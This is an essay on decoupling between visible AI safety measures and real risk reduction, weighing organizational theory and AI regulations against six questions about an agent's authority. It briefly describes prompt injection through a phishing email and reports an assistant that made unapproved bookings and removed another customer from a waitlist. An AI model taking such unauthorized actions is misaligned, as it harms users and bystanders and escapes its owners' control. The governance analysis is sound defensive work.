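# Decoupling between visible AI safety measures and actual risk reduction in organizations

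## What decoupling means, and what it means to manage an AI agent

Decoupling, in the study of organizations, is a lasting gap between what an organization formally adopts and what it does or achieves. A school can have a curriculum that its teachers don't follow, and a factory can run a safety programme for years without its workers getting any safer. The idea comes from sociology and is about half a century old. It is now also applied to artificial intelligence, because organizations that build or use AI now publish safety policies, filter their models' outputs and obtain certificates, and it isn't obvious how much any of this lowers the risk of harm.

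A hypothetical online retailer has a written AI policy that promises human oversight and careful handling of personal data. Its customer-service assistant has an output filter, which is software that checks what a model receives or produces and blocks what it classifies as harmful. The assistant also has to look up orders, so the engineer who set it up gave it a password to the customer database. The password never expires, and it gives access to read, change and delete data in every table, not only the orders. A year later, nobody has replaced it, and nobody is sure who else has a copy.

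A customer or regulator who examines this company can read the policy and try out the filter. Both are visible measures, meaning safety measures that outsiders can see or be shown. Outsiders don't see the password, which accounts for most of the potential damage. If an attacker tricks the assistant, or the assistant misreads a request, it can delete the customer records without producing any offensive text for the filter to catch.

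The retailer is made up, but the password is realistic. In *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the security specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an AI agent working. People leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and anyone who finds one can use it, because the key doesn't prove who is presenting it. Fisher and Galluzzo drew on public comments and conversations with industry, which is decent evidence that specialists know the pattern well but doesn't show how many companies share it.

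### Why organizations separate their rules from their work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organizations have so much formal structure, such as departments, policies and procedures, if it doesn't direct the work. The standard theory, which goes back to Max Weber, held that organizations have this structure because it coordinates complicated work. But researchers who looked inside organizations kept finding that people broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and ran inspections too vague to control anything.

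Their answer is legitimacy, meaning acceptance by regulators, customers, investors and the public as a proper organization. People share ideas about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas myths, by which they mean that people take them for granted as right, whether or not anyone has checked that they work. A myth in this sense may be true. An organization gains trust, money and some protection from blame by adopting the expected elements, and looks negligent if it leaves them out. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a building needs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces it. Economic forecasts similarly reassure investors even if nobody reads them, and after a failure managers can use them to show that they had decided prudently.

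Meyer and Rowan divide their argument into six propositions, of which the last four matter most for AI. Proposition 3, described above, is that organizations that build socially approved elements into their formal structure gain legitimacy and resources and are more likely to survive, regardless of how efficiently they work.

Rules that win broad approval are general, so they may not fit the particular work an organization does. A mandated curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a given classroom. Rules from different parts of society also contradict each other, and an organization that wants broad support adopts all of them. If it then tried to follow its rules strictly and checked whether it had, it would mostly produce a public record of its own inconsistency.

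Meyer and Rowan consider four solutions and find each inadequate. The organization can refuse to adopt the expected elements, but then it loses the support that came with them. It can follow them rigidly and cut itself off from the outside, but people will eventually notice that it can't manage its dealings with anyone. It can admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, but this undermines its legitimacy. Or it can promise reform, but this concedes that its present structure isn't valid.

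According to proposition 4, organizations instead separate their formal structure from the work, and the parts of that structure from each other, because attempts to control and coordinate the work create conflict and reduce legitimacy. The rules remain in place, but staff do what the situation needs. Goals become vague, and managers stop collecting performance data. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore cure rates.

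Such an organization holds together because people inside and outside assume that everyone is doing their job. According to Proposition 5, the more an organization's structure comes from these shared myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith. According to Proposition 6, it also tries to minimize inspection and evaluation, both by its own managers and by outsiders, because inspection signals distrust and might uncover problems. Since the wider society also expects inspections, organizations usually keep them as ceremonies, carried out in a form that is unlikely to reveal a problem. Accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies accept credentials at face value, which gives them a more stable relationship with the organization than checking would.

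If this applies to the retailer, its business customers will ask for the AI policy and the retailer will supply it, but neither side will be keen to list what the assistant can access with its password.

Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith in loosely coupled organizations are "in no way fraudulent", and they thought that committed staff often make things work backstage in ways that the formal rules don't describe. They took no position on whether these organizations serve society well or badly overall. Separating formal rules from practice can shelter ineffective work, but binding people to a larger purpose might also make them more effective in the long run. A gap between an AI company's policy and its practice therefore doesn't by itself establish dishonesty.

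The paper is also theoretical, and it closes with a list of studies that could test it. It predicts that the amount of decoupling will vary with how easily outsiders can judge the product. An education is much harder to inspect than a car, so schools depend more on outsiders' confidence than car makers do. AI safety is hard to place on that scale because an administrator can list exactly what a password opens, but nobody can easily count the harms that a filter prevented.

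### Unkept rules and useless rules

For a long time researchers used "decoupling" almost only for cases where an organization adopts a policy and doesn't carry it out, which Bromley and Powell (2012) call policy-practice decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, they argue that this focus hid a more common and more consequential problem, means-ends decoupling, where an organization carries out a policy but doesn't achieve the policy's purpose. Demands for accountability and transparency have grown, so organizations face more pressure to do what their policies say, and many comply without getting the intended result.

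They expect the means-ends gap to cause problems of its own. Organizations that try to monitor activities with unclear effects build increasingly complicated internal structures, keep reforming themselves, and often divert resources from their core goals. A useless rule that everyone follows takes up more time than a rule that everyone ignores, and it probably also takes up attention that a better measure would have needed.

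Organizations can adopt the same formal measure with very different results. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area about business practices such as strategic planning. Of these nonprofits, 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first, and the plans varied enormously. Some leaders believed fervently in planning, while others struggled to put their plans into practice. The researchers attribute unimplemented plans to a lack of will or capacity. An outsider who sees only that a nonprofit has a plan can't tell whether it never meant to follow the plan or doesn't know how.

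Their other category covers practices that become routine but are only loosely connected to the organization's core goals. Auditing is one of their examples. Organizations create audit committees and audit officers and carry out the audits, but the work stays isolated in its own unit. This is slightly different from a policy that fails to achieve its own purpose, and the difference matters for AI safety. The useful test of a retailer's AI filter is whether it reduces the harm it is meant to reduce, not whether it increases sales. From here on, "means-ends decoupling" refers only to a measure that is in use but does not achieve its own purpose.

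AI agents provide a clear example of each gap. Security staff have long told people not to share passwords. Yet according to NIST, it has quickly become common for individuals to give agents their personal and work credentials. The rule still exists, but people ignore it. One consequence is that the company's records attribute the agent's actions to an employee.

The means-ends case concerns approvals. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every new tool or data source before an agent uses it, and enforces this without exception. The agent sends requests all day. Its user learns to click "allow" to keep the work moving, and soon clicks without reading. Every action still gets the human approval that the policy requires, but the approval involves almost no judgment. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this with an attack in which criminals bombard someone with login prompts until the person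 accepts one. They call that attack well documented. The analogy to agents is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it.

### How closing one gap can widen the other

The approvals example also suggests that the two gaps may not be independent. Wijen (2014) developed a theory based on that idea in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, which examines voluntary sustainability standards, such as those behind the labels on fair-trade coffee and certified timber. These standards operate under high opacity, meaning that outsiders have difficulty seeing what producers do, tracing cause and effect, and measuring the results.

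Wijen traces opacity to three conditions. Cause and effect are hard to trace, so even well-meaning producers may not know what compliance takes. Practices differ from place to place, so producers who copy their neighbours may copy the wrong thing. And much behaviour is invisible to outsiders, so a producer can get the benefits of a label without doing what it requires. To close the policy-practice gap under these conditions, a standard-setter has to write concrete and uniform rules, back them with strong incentives and monitoring, and teach everyone the same "best practices".

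But the same complex causes and local differences mean that a uniform rule will often be wrong for a particular case. Wijen's main illustration is the categorical ban on child labour, a concrete rule that an inspector can check. He cites critics of Fairtrade who reported that many small farmers feared enforcement would cut their families' income, and with it their children's chances of going to school. In a very poor region, he suggests, limiting children's hours and requiring the employer to provide schooling might protect them better, but the ban rules this out. A strict rule also stops people who know the local situation from trying something that would serve the goal better.

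According to Wijen, the remedies for the two gaps conflict because the rigidity that secures compliance works against the flexibility needed to achieve the goal. He isn't claiming that an organization with less of one gap always has more of the other. He thinks standard-setters can reduce the conflict but not remove it. They can think through a rule's side effects before imposing it, select and train members who share the standard's goals, and combine a few universal principles with rules tailored to particular settings.

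The paper is conceptual, and its examples illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it. In the research Wijen reviews on whether sustainability standards work, some studies found benefits, others found modest ones, and some found none or a negative relation. He also limits the argument to opaque fields. In sport, where results are easy to observe, strict doping tests need not undermine fair play.

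That limit matters a good deal for AI. It is hard to observe whether a person's approval reflects real attention, so a company that responds to skipped approvals by requiring approval for everything could easily do what Wijen describes. It is much easier to check whether the retailer's assistant can delete customer records. A strict rule against that power has some side effects, since somebody will occasionally need a record deleted, but it's hard to see how the rule would defeat its own purpose. The trade-off is therefore a much stronger reason for caution about strict rules on judgment than about strict rules on access.

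In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) objected to Wijen's use of the word "decoupling" for a means-ends gap, which they argued is plain ineffectiveness. In their view, closing that gap is a technical problem of cost, performance and design, whereas policy-practice decoupling concerns how organizations keep their legitimacy under conflicting demands. They also found the theory too static. When a company publicly promises more than it does, critics can make the promise hard to abandon by holding the company to it, and the gap may then close over time.

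Wijen (2015), in *Coupling, Not Decoupling, Should Be Institutional Theory's Mantra*, conceded that symbolic adoption may later become substantive. But he doubted that the process is ever completed in opaque fields, where people interpret the same rule differently and adopters often have their own interests. He didn't change his position on the term itself, and he saw no reason for institutional theory to avoid questions of effectiveness.

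Haack and Schoeneborn have a point about the word "decoupling." A filter that fails in its first month just doesn't work yet. The term becomes reasonable when the company keeps the filter, and keeps earning trust for it, long after people could have found out that it doesn't serve its purpose. Their distinction is also useful in practice because the two gaps need different repairs. A company can close a policy-practice gap by doing what it said it would do, but if the measure itself is wrong, doing more of it won't help.

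### Six questions about an agent's authority

Decoupling matters more when AI systems can do more than write text. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) makes the usual distinction between generative AI, which creates content for people to use, and agentic AI, which connects to other software and can plan and take actions without human intervention. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, for example by changing files, sending messages or running code. It inherits the weaknesses of the language model inside it. The guidance describes an attacker who hides instructions in a phishing email, so that an agent monitoring the inbox reads them and downloads malware. This is called prompt injection. It may cause a chatbot to write something embarrassing, but the damage an agent can do depends on what its owner has allowed it to access.

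The Australian agency wrote the guidance with five others from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, named privilege escalation and accountability gaps among the new risks when it announced the guidance. Privilege escalation means that an agent, or someone who controls it, gains more access than anyone intended. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks and never granting them broad or unrestricted access.

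Managing an agent means managing its authority, and one can find out whether a company does so by asking six questions:

1. Who is the agent? It needs an identity and credentials of its own, tied to the person or system that operates it. If it borrows an employee's login, nobody can tell afterwards which of the two acted.
2. What can it reach? The honest answer covers every system and every piece of data that its credentials open, including those that nobody had in mind. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent may also come across forgotten credentials and use them to go further.
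3. What may it do there? Reading an order and deleting it are different powers over the same record.
4. What needs a person's approval?
5. What goes on record? A useful log covers the agent's actions and their outcomes, links them to whoever authorized them, and resists tampering.
6. How fast can someone stop it and withdraw its access? These are two separate jobs. Switching off the assistant does nothing about a copied password, which keeps working for whoever has it.

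Most of the list follows *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper NIST published to ask industry how identity standards should apply to agents. It has little on halting an agent that is already running. On that point, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended in July that organizations have mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent's operations, alongside live monitoring and logging.

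The retailer does badly on all six. Its assistant's only identity is a password that other programs may share. The assistant can do anything in the database without a person's approval. The database log shows that somebody used the password, but not who. An engineer who wanted to cut the assistant off quickly would have to change the password without knowing what else would break, and might well hesitate.

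The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For the retailer, that could mean a credential that lets the assistant read only the orders of the customer it is talking to and expires when the conversation ends. A company can set such limits in an allow-list of the systems, data and actions an agent may use, and enforce it from outside the agent. Outside enforcement matters because an attacker's prompt may override an instruction not to delete records, while a database that blocks deletions from the agent's credential will block them whatever prompt the model receives.

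A small Australian incident shows why an agent's access to a system and the actions it may take there should be decided separately. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved either step, and the assistant couldn't put the customer back. The agency's account contains no sign of a break-in or of harmful text that a filter could have blocked. The assistant needed access to the booking system to do its task, and the problem was the actions it could take there without asking.

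Least privilege is easier to recommend than to set. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish it when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. It is easy to predict what an agent needs to look up an order, but not what it needs to find a fault in a large body of code. If the agent's limits are too tight, its user may lend it a personal login to get the job done, which brings back the policy-practice gap. They also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user may have the right to see each piece but not the combined answer.

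NIST has not settled these questions. NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the work, lists the status of its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* as "Soliciting Comments", with a draft project description among the later steps. A retailer can fairly say that nobody has told it how to govern a coding agent with open-ended tasks. But that doesn't excuse giving the agent a permanent password to everything, because, as Fisher and Galluzzo point out, existing standards already let a company issue short-lived, narrowly limited credentials.

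Several readers raised a more basic objection in comments under the NIST post. An agent can have a known identity and valid permission for each step and still do something its owner never intended, because it switched tools or passed part of the job to another agent. Permissions limit what an agent can access, but not how it uses that access. That seems right, and it means a company could have good answers to the six questions, enforce every limit, and still suffer harm from what an agent does within those limits. But narrow limits at least cap the damage without anyone having to predict what the model will do.

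### From pressure to result

The retailer's story has four stages: pressure, an adopted measure, enforced practice and a result. It can go wrong between any two of them. The pressure comes from a large customer that asks for an AI policy before it will sign a contract. Suppliers tend to end up with similar policies because they hear the same request, imitate each other and hire people with the same training, a process that sociologists call isomorphism. The retailer adopts a measure when it writes its policy and buys its filter. It has an enforced practice only if its engineers then replace the standing password with narrow credentials. The result is whether fewer customers have their records leaked or wiped. Policy-practice decoupling is a break between measure and practice, and means-ends decoupling is a break between practice and result.

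Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. The policy document shows only that the retailer adopted a policy. Learning about practice requires checking the database permissions and what happens when the assistant tries to exceed them. Results are the hardest to establish, because one would expect a year without incidents from a well-guarded database and also from an open one that nobody has attacked yet.

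## Why organizations adopt similar safety measures, and what the frameworks ask

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) gave the standard account of isomorphism in *The Iron Cage Revisited*. They argued that once organizations form a recognizable field, managers who each try to change their own organization for sensible reasons make all of them more alike. Isomorphism would lead the retailer and its competitors to adopt similar AI policies, regardless of what their assistants can do.

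The idea came partly from watching students. Powell, who later co-wrote the work on means-ends decoupling, recalls in Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* that colourfully dressed students changed into muted business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews because they believed nobody would take them seriously otherwise.

### Coercion, imitation and professional habit

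DiMaggio and Powell named three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from organizations that others depend on, and from expectations in the wider society. A government can threaten a fine, and a large buyer can refuse to sign a contract. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017) gives the example of buyers who require an ISO certificate from their suppliers. In AI, the leading law is the European Union's AI Act, and the obvious certificate to demand is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. A supplier that might lose a contract over a missing certificate has good reason to get one, whether or not it expects its AI agents to become safer.

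Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, thought that institutional theory adds little to cases like this, because an older theory, resource dependence, already explains why a company complies to keep more powerful customers. That seems right about the retailer's first contract, but the two theories make different predictions about what happens afterwards. Resource dependence predicts that a retailer that wrote its AI policy for one customer will let it lapse when that customer leaves, while institutional theory predicts that the retailer will keep it if its managers have come to think that every proper company has one.

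Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who don't know what works copy organizations that look successful, and which organizations they copy may have little to do with the problem they need to solve. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study that found that an elite bank, when benchmarking, copied prestigious firms and firms it had recruited executives from.

Frontier safety frameworks may be an example of AI developers copying each other's safety measures. In these documents, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and the three had a broadly similar design. This sequence is consistent with copying, but two other factors could also explain the similarity. The labs hire from the same pool of safety researchers, and governments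 were asking for such documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them.

Normative pressure comes from professions, since people with the same training bring the same idea of good practice to every employer. A survey of business leaders in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), run with the consultancy McKinsey, found that information security was the function most often in charge of AI governance, at 21% of organizations in 2025. Many security managers already know ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security. ISO gives its management standards a common structure, so ISO/IEC 42001 will look familiar to these managers and be easy for them to recommend.

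Consultants also encourage organizations to adopt similar measures. Tolbert and Zucker describe "champions", people with a material stake in a practice who persuade others that they share a problem and that the practice solves it. Personnel managers, then a new profession, did this for formal hiring and performance reviews after the Second World War. AI consultants have a receptive market, because 59% of the organizations in the Stanford survey named gaps in knowledge and training as a main obstacle to responsible AI. Such widespread uncertainty also makes organizations more likely to copy one another, although the survey didn't cover copying.

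### Which rules companies cite

The same survey asked which rules had influenced organizations' decisions about responsible AI. Respondents could name several.

| Rule or standard | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | not an option | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | not an option | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
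| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None | 17% | 12% |

The figures for ISO and NIST are high for voluntary texts, but they can't be compared with earlier years because the survey first offered those answers in 2025. The longer list of answers may also explain some of the fall in the GDPR and OECD figures. The survey left out China, and it recorded what leaders said had influenced them. That influence could range from redesigning a system to adding a paragraph to a policy.

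A rule's influence doesn't seem to depend much on its legal force. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems didn't yet apply in 2025, but 43% of organizations cited the Act. Slightly more organizations cited the US executive order in 2025 than in 2024, although the president had revoked the Biden-era order in early 2025. Perhaps they had a later order in mind, or they had built their procedures around the old one and saw no reason to change them.

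### What is in force

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These are either safety components of regulated products (Annex I) or systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III). Most of the Act's other rules began to apply by 2 August 2026. In 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

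One official reason for the delay was a shortage of harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the Commission has requested and officially published. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management in organizations that provide AI systems, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore had a standard for how they run their procedures before they had one for how well their systems resist attack. Meyer and Rowan might have predicted that order, but procedures may also be easier to agree on.

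The NIST framework, first released in 2023, is voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, published the same year, is also voluntary unless a customer requires it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Hardly any of this binds the retailer. An assistant that looks up orders is unlikely to count as high-risk, and the retailer doesn't train frontier models. If it has European customers, the GDPR covers its database password by requiring security appropriate to the risk, but the GDPR predates today's AI agents and doesn't mention them. For an ordinary company with an ordinary agent, the strongest AI-specific pressure may well come from its customers' questionnaires, and the questions depend on which frameworks the people who write them have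 read.

### The texts against the six questions

In the table, "required" means anyone subject to a text, or claiming to follow it, must do the thing. "Implied" means a careful reader could derive it from a broader duty. The NIST and ISO rows refer to the 2023 editions, the SB 53 row refers to the law as California enacted it in 2025, and the system design row refers to the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

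| Text | Who is the agent? | What can it reach? | What may it do there? | What needs approval? | What goes on record? | How can someone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties of users of high-risk systems | Absent | Absent | Implied: follow the instructions, Art. 26(1) | Implied: assign human oversight, Art. 26(2) | Required: keep logs six months, Art. 26(6) | Required: suspend use if risky, Art. 26(5) |
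| AI Act, design of high-risk systems | Absent | Implied: cybersecurity, Art. 15(5) | Implied: oversight to match autonomy, Art. 14(3) | Implied: power to override, Art. 14(4)(d) | Required: automatic logging, Art. 12(1) | Required: stop button or similar, Art. 14(4)(e) |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Implied: inventory of systems, Govern 1.6 | Implied: security evaluation, Measure 2.7 | Implied: documented scope, Map 3.3 | Implied: oversight processes, Map 3.5 | Implied: monitoring in use, Measure 2.4 | Required: means to deactivate, Manage 2.4 |
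| ISO/IEC 42001 | Absent | Absent | Implied: intended use, A.9.4 | Implied: processes for responsible use, A.9.2 | Required: event logs, A.6.2.8 | Implied: operation and monitoring, A.6.2.6 |
| California SB 53 | Absent | Absent | Implied: risks of internal use, § 22757.12(a)(10) | Absent | Implied: incident reports, § 22757.13 | Implied: incident response, § 22757.12(a)(8) |

Some of these marks are debatable, especially where a general duty could cover almost anything. But none of the texts requires an agent to have its own identity or a limit on the systems and data it can reach. Those two columns cover most of the retailer's problem. The retailer could keep its permanent password to the whole database and still show some evidence of meeting every requirement in the table.

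The AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, can reasonably leave access control to ISO/IEC 27001, which has had controls on identities, access rights and privileged accounts for years. But a buyer can't conclude from ISO/IEC 42001 alone that a supplier has made any specific commitment about what its agents can access.

Official guidance on agents goes further. The six national agencies advise against broad or unrestricted access, which is closer to a limit on reach than anything in the table. NIST's concept paper addresses the first column directly, though mostly as questions. But neither document obliges private companies to do anything.

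The texts do best on stopping a system. Even there, they cover switching off or suspending the AI system, but not cancelling its credentials.

### How a document comes to count

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system, to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article doesn't define how much competence is necessary, which actions these people must see before they happen, or how many systems one person may oversee. Under Article 26(3), deployers remain free to organize their own resources and activities when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a repost of the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, has the same opening duties, so the Digital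 Omnibus doesn't seem to have made them more specific.

There are good reasons to write the law as a general duty, since a hospital and a bank need different kinds of oversight, and Wijen warns against uniform rules for judgment in his argument about opaque fields. But a general duty is also easy to satisfy on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, observes that teams tend to answer the oversight duty by pointing to an organizational chart. It argues that a chart isn't a control, and that evidence of oversight would be a named reviewer with the power to decide, a trigger for stepping in, a route for escalation and a record of what happens when the system misbehaves. This is a practitioner's impression and isn't based on a count. Still, it describes quite exactly the step from adopting a measure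 to enforcing it, and nothing in Article 26's oversight clause would prevent a company from offering only the chart.

Three other parts of the article leave similar room:

- Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor holds the logs, the duty may come to very little.
- A bank meets the duty to monitor its system by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The bank's existing compliance work then counts as AI monitoring, whether or not anyone designed it with AI in mind.
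- Deployers must use the system according to the provider's instructions. This one can work in either direction. If the instructions tell the user to give the system read-only access, a general duty becomes a specific limit. If they just recommend "appropriate security", it stays general.

ISO/IEC 42001 also gives organizations discretion. An organization chooses controls from the standard's annex according to its own risk assessment, and it may exclude a control if it writes down why. That is reasonable for a standard that has to fit both a small software firm and a ministry, but it means that two organizations can conform while doing quite different things.

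California's SB 53 requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, and forbids materially false statements about that compliance. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The law in effect makes it unlawful to break a voluntary promise, which directly addresses policy-practice decoupling. It does less about means-ends decoupling, because developers decide what their frameworks contain and can comply easily by promising little. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, which pushes them to write similar frameworks.

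Some clauses are much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. Article 26(10) covers police who search recorded material for a suspect using remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. They must get authorization, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need it when first identifying a suspect from objective facts. Each use must be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data linked to that use. They must record every use in the police file, and they can't make a decision that harms someone legally based only on the system's output.

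This specifies most of what the oversight clause leaves open, including who approves, by when, and what follows a refusal. It shows that legislators can write precise limits on an AI system's use when they know which use they fear. But the limit is only a legal one, since Article 26 doesn't require software that blocks a search until the authorization arrives. Article 14 comes closest in the Act to enforcement by design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, which an inspector could test quickly.

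Research on AI in government is often similarly general. Peters, in *Responsible implementation of AI in government*, a 2026 review of 24 peer-reviewed studies, found that eight named no concrete governance mechanism. Eight mentioned standards, four mentioned ethics boards, only two mentioned impact assessments, and only two mentioned audits. The studies that dealt with responsible AI in government defined the term implicitly or not at all. Peters concludes that many governance practices are symbolic. The counts are evidence about what researchers write, and an agency may have controls that no scholar has described. Still, specialists can discuss responsible AI at length without naming a mechanism, so it isn't surprising that a company's policy can too.

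### Are companies becoming alike?

Most research on isomorphism assumes that organizations in a field become more alike, and studies how practices spread. Boxenbaum and Jonsson found few studies that test this assumption, with conflicting results. A meta-analysis found that all three pressures make organizations more alike. But as American higher education matured, colleges' programmes became less alike, apparently because the colleges were competing for students. In one study, American schools were more alike at the higher administrative levels than at the levels closer to teaching. Among British public bodies, researchers found a lot of similarity when they measured compliance with the pressure, but much less when they measured whether the organizations had converged on one practice.

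The Stanford survey fits the pattern seen in the schools and the British public bodies. In 2025, 11% of organizations said they had no responsible-AI policies, down from 24% a year earlier, so most now have the same kind of document. Who is responsible for it varies much more. Information security had the main responsibility in 21% of organizations, risk and compliance in 19%, dedicated AI governance roles in 17%, and data and analytics in 13%, with the rest spread across other arrangements. The survey also scored the maturity of companies' practices on a four-point scale. The gap between the highest and lowest regional averages narrowed only slightly, from 0.4 points in 2024 to 0.3 in 2025, and these averages could hide large differences between companies.

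So companies have converged on having a policy, and the evidence that they have converged on a practice is weak.

### Copying or learning

Similarity doesn't show that a measure is ceremonial, either. Hospitals all wash instruments because it works. Companies might adopt the same AI controls because each has looked at the evidence, or because they saw early adopters get good results. Tolbert and Zucker regard following early adopters as efficient, because creating a new procedure is expensive and other organizations have already tested the existing ones.

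Outsiders usually see who adopted a measure but not what happened next. Tolbert and Zucker draw on economists' models of people who decide in sequence. Suppose, for example, that a safety measure is useless, but a company's own trial of it gives a misleadingly good result one time in three. Companies decide one after another, each knowing its own trial result and what the earlier companies chose. A company whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by its own trial.

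If a measure is useless, the first two companies to try it both get misleadingly good results one time in nine, and both adopt it. Even if the third company's trial goes badly, it sees two adoptions, infers two good trials, and concludes that the evidence is two to one in favour, so it adopts the measure too. Every later company is in the same position. If the first two trials give opposite results, they cancel out and the next two companies start afresh. Over a long enough sequence, the industry settles on the useless measure one time in five.

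A company that relied only on its own trial would be wrong one time in three, so it is sensible for each company to copy others. But a hundred adoptions may rest on the evidence of two trials. Nearly nine in ten companies have an AI policy, but this is much weaker evidence that policies work than favorable results in nine out of ten independent tests would be.

Learning and imitation should lead companies to behave differently. Companies that are learning would likely ask earlier adopters for results, start with the measures that fit their own risks, and drop or repair a measure after a test shows that it fails. For example, a company whose agents can delete records would tighten permissions first, while one whose chatbot talks to teenagers would start with its filter. Companies that are imitating would likely adopt similar wording whatever their agents do, and keep it even after evidence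 that the measure fails.

The timing of adoption may also indicate why an organization adopted a practice. Tolbert and Zucker argue that an organization's characteristics predict adoption well early on, when managers are solving a particular problem, but poorly later, when the practice has become normal. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a study of long-term pay plans for chief executives, which found that late adopters were less likely than early ones to carry out the plans they had announced. Boxenbaum and Jonsson also report a later challenge to this simple account, in which both early and late adopters expected gains in efficiency and legitimacy. Motives are evidently mixed, so a late adoption date is only a reason to check a company's practice.

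In 2025, 25% of organizations in the survey said that responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% the year before. But only 8% reported having had any AI incident, the same share as in 2024. Some organizations may have had incidents in earlier years or counted near misses, but many of the reported reductions are probably impressions rather than measured declines. More organizations, 30%, said their policies had increased customer trust, which is the benefit that Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts even for a policy that does nothing else.

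The reason organizations adopt similar measures probably differs from one measure to another. Permissions are easy to test, so if the industry converges on narrow credentials, there is a good chance that it's because they work. The effects of an AI policy or an oversight committee are harder to see, so imitation could explain more of their adoption. The survey figures don't show which explanation is right, because they don't connect a company's policies to what its agents can do. Copying also isn't always bad, since a retailer that replaced its password only because a competitor had done so would be just as well protected.

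### Whether policymakers want more than a show

*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, by Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, argues that policymakers often don't want organizations to follow the rules they write, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. In this "institutional game", policymakers promote a practice in public while silently expecting organizations to adopt it only ceremonially. Saying so openly would embarrass them, so they rely on organizations to understand the unstated expectation. An organization that doesn't understand it may take the demand at face value, which the paper calls an "institutional accident".

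Their main example is an international development charity. Donors wanted proof that it managed their money rationally, so its British head office began counting the people who benefited from its work. The Asian office took the count seriously. It repeated projects that raised the count, avoided advocacy work whose effects were hard to count, and built toilets without much evidence that anyone's health improved. The director for Asia told the researchers, "In the books it's a success story", and then called it a failure. The staff would have done less harm to the work if they had decoupled the count from it, reporting the number and otherwise carrying on as before.

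Ramoglou and colleagues limit their argument to auditing and accounting practices that turn organizational life into numbers, and they explicitly exclude practices that express ethical commitments. AI governance contains both. A maturity score or a count of completed risk assessments resembles the charity's statistic, but applying the theory to a duty to protect people from a dangerous system goes beyond their argument.

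AI law shows only ambiguous signs of such a game, such as the vague oversight clause and the postponed deadlines. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Digital Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only bought itself time. But Raposo's complaint is that the Act regulates too much and requires too much of high-risk systems, which would be a strange complaint if nobody expected companies to follow the rules. Legislators who wanted purely symbolic rules would have had less reason to wait for technical standards, although waiting also spares them a fight with industry. The strict conditions on police searches are also hard to explain as purely symbolic.

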